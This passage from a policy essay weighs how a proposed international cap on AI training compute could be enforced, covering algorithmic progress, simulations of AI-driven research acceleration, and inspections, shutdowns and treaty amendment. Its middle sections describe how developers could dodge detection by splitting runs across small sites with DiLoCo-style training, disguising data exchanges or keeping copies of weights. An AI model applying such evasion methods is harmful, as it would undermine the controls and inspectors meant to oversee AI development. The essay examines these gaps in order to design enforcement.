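These calculations assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a ban, but progress might slow because some improvements help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements: the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it is trained on.

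In those experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, and the gap kept growing with scale. If that is generally true, capping the size of training runs would also cap much of the benefit from new algorithms. However, the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to runs near MIRI's limit involves a lot of guesswork. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI similarly concluded from past research that the biggest advances had needed large amounts of computing to develop and test.

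Researchers would also adapt to a ban. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on computing might lead them to make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Much recent progress may also have come from better training data, which existing models can write and a limit on FLOP does not control. In one early example, DistilBERT learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97 per cent of its abilities using about 3 per cent of the computation.

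AI systems might take over the research as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. This never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it happened in 85 per cent of those where efficiency improved fastest.

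Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, which a ban would be designed to create, so the 49 per cent figure is not a forecast for a world with a ban. The model is still relevant because it concerns chips that run AI systems, and MIRI's draft would let people keep running existing systems. If those systems could do useful research, interviewing human scientists would no longer be enough to enforce the draft's restrictions on research.

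### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also avoid attention by dividing a training run among small sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. With DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. The sites exchange far less data this way, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. In late 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The run used about 6 × 10²² operations, which is below MIRI's limit today but above the equivalent limit in the three-year example.

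MIRI's draft already counts chips that work together as a single group, even if they are in different places, so splitting a run across sites would not make it legal. The problem is finding the sites. To reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, a developer would need 61 groups of 16 H100s, and somebody might well notice one of them. After three years of threefold annual improvement, three groups would be enough.

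Barnett mentions a possible memory limit for undeclared clusters. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, while training a trillion-parameter model takes around 16 terabytes for the weights and working data. A memory limit could therefore prevent small sites from training the largest models, but it would not stop them from training smaller models that had become more capable. Internet companies could also look for regular data exchanges between sites, but a skilled operator might disguise them.

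### Copies of existing weights

A finished model is much harder to control than a training run. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few can run it. The weights of the largest public models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable disk. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to another country that every copy is gone.

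The draft lets people run existing models because its drafters do not consider them catastrophically dangerous. But an undeclared group of 16 H100s could reach the draft's limit on further training of such a model in about six months. If someone trained a truly dangerous model before the ban or in secret, inspectors would have to watch every cluster capable of running it. That is the best argument for starting early, although Barnett concedes that nobody can identify when it becomes too late.

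### Inspectors, idle chips and money

The ban on ozone-damaging CFCs shows why inspectors would have to keep returning after the first shutdowns. Countries had reported that production of CFC-11 had ended by 2010. In 2018 scientists found that emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the violation from a distance because the gas builds up in the air, but inspectors would have to visit data centres to check for AI chips.

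Koopmanschap and Barten expect more people to become able to break the limit as it falls, which would make it more expensive to enforce. Nuclear inspections give a rough idea of the cost. The IAEA spends around €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards at about 1,300 facilities and other locations, or some €115,000 each. At that rate, checking the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts would cost between €1.2 billion and €3.5 billion a year. Even the higher figure is only about twice the price of the chips in one example site. Many data centres have no AI chips and would need little attention, while the biggest AI sites would need permanent staff.

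Idle chips need constant supervision. An example site could restart and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours, so weekly visits would be useless. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the most reliable control, because the operator can cut power to all the chips in a monitored building from one point. Inspectors could then seal the power connection and fit an alarm that alerts them as soon as current flows.

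A government could eventually buy the idle chips and destroy them. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 each year. At that rate, the example site's $1.6 billion of chips would be worth about $430 million after five years. But if the ban also stopped chip production, old chips might become scarce and keep their value.

### Changing the limit and lifting orders

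A treaty that had to be ratified again each time the limit fell would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, offers a better model. A two-thirds vote of its members can tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already controls, if the majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change binds every member after six months, including those that voted against it. The United States and China might not accept being outvoted on AI. If the necessary limit fell tenfold each year, it would also fall by about two-thirds during the six-month wait.

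Owners also need a way to get an order lifted, or they have little reason to cooperate. An order could expire after a year unless inspectors renewed it, and end sooner if the owner removed the fast links between servers and used the chips only for permitted work. American judges can already modify or end an injunction when circumstances change. Setting the conditions in advance would make it harder for a minister to trade a data centre's reopening for an unrelated favour. The owner of a site closed by mistake should not have to wait for the annual review.

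Political support may be the hardest thing to maintain. Barnett expects businesses and the public to become more dependent on AI, and AI companies to lobby against restrictions. Letting people keep using existing models would make a ban less disruptive at first, but it would also leave thousands of working chips in place. If the ban succeeded, voters would see no disaster to remind them why they had accepted it.

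Kazakhstan shows how far a government's attitude to cryptocurrency mining can shift. It took in miners from China in 2021, then rationed their electricity and cracked down on illegal operators. In 2026 it signed a decree offering the industry tax exemptions.
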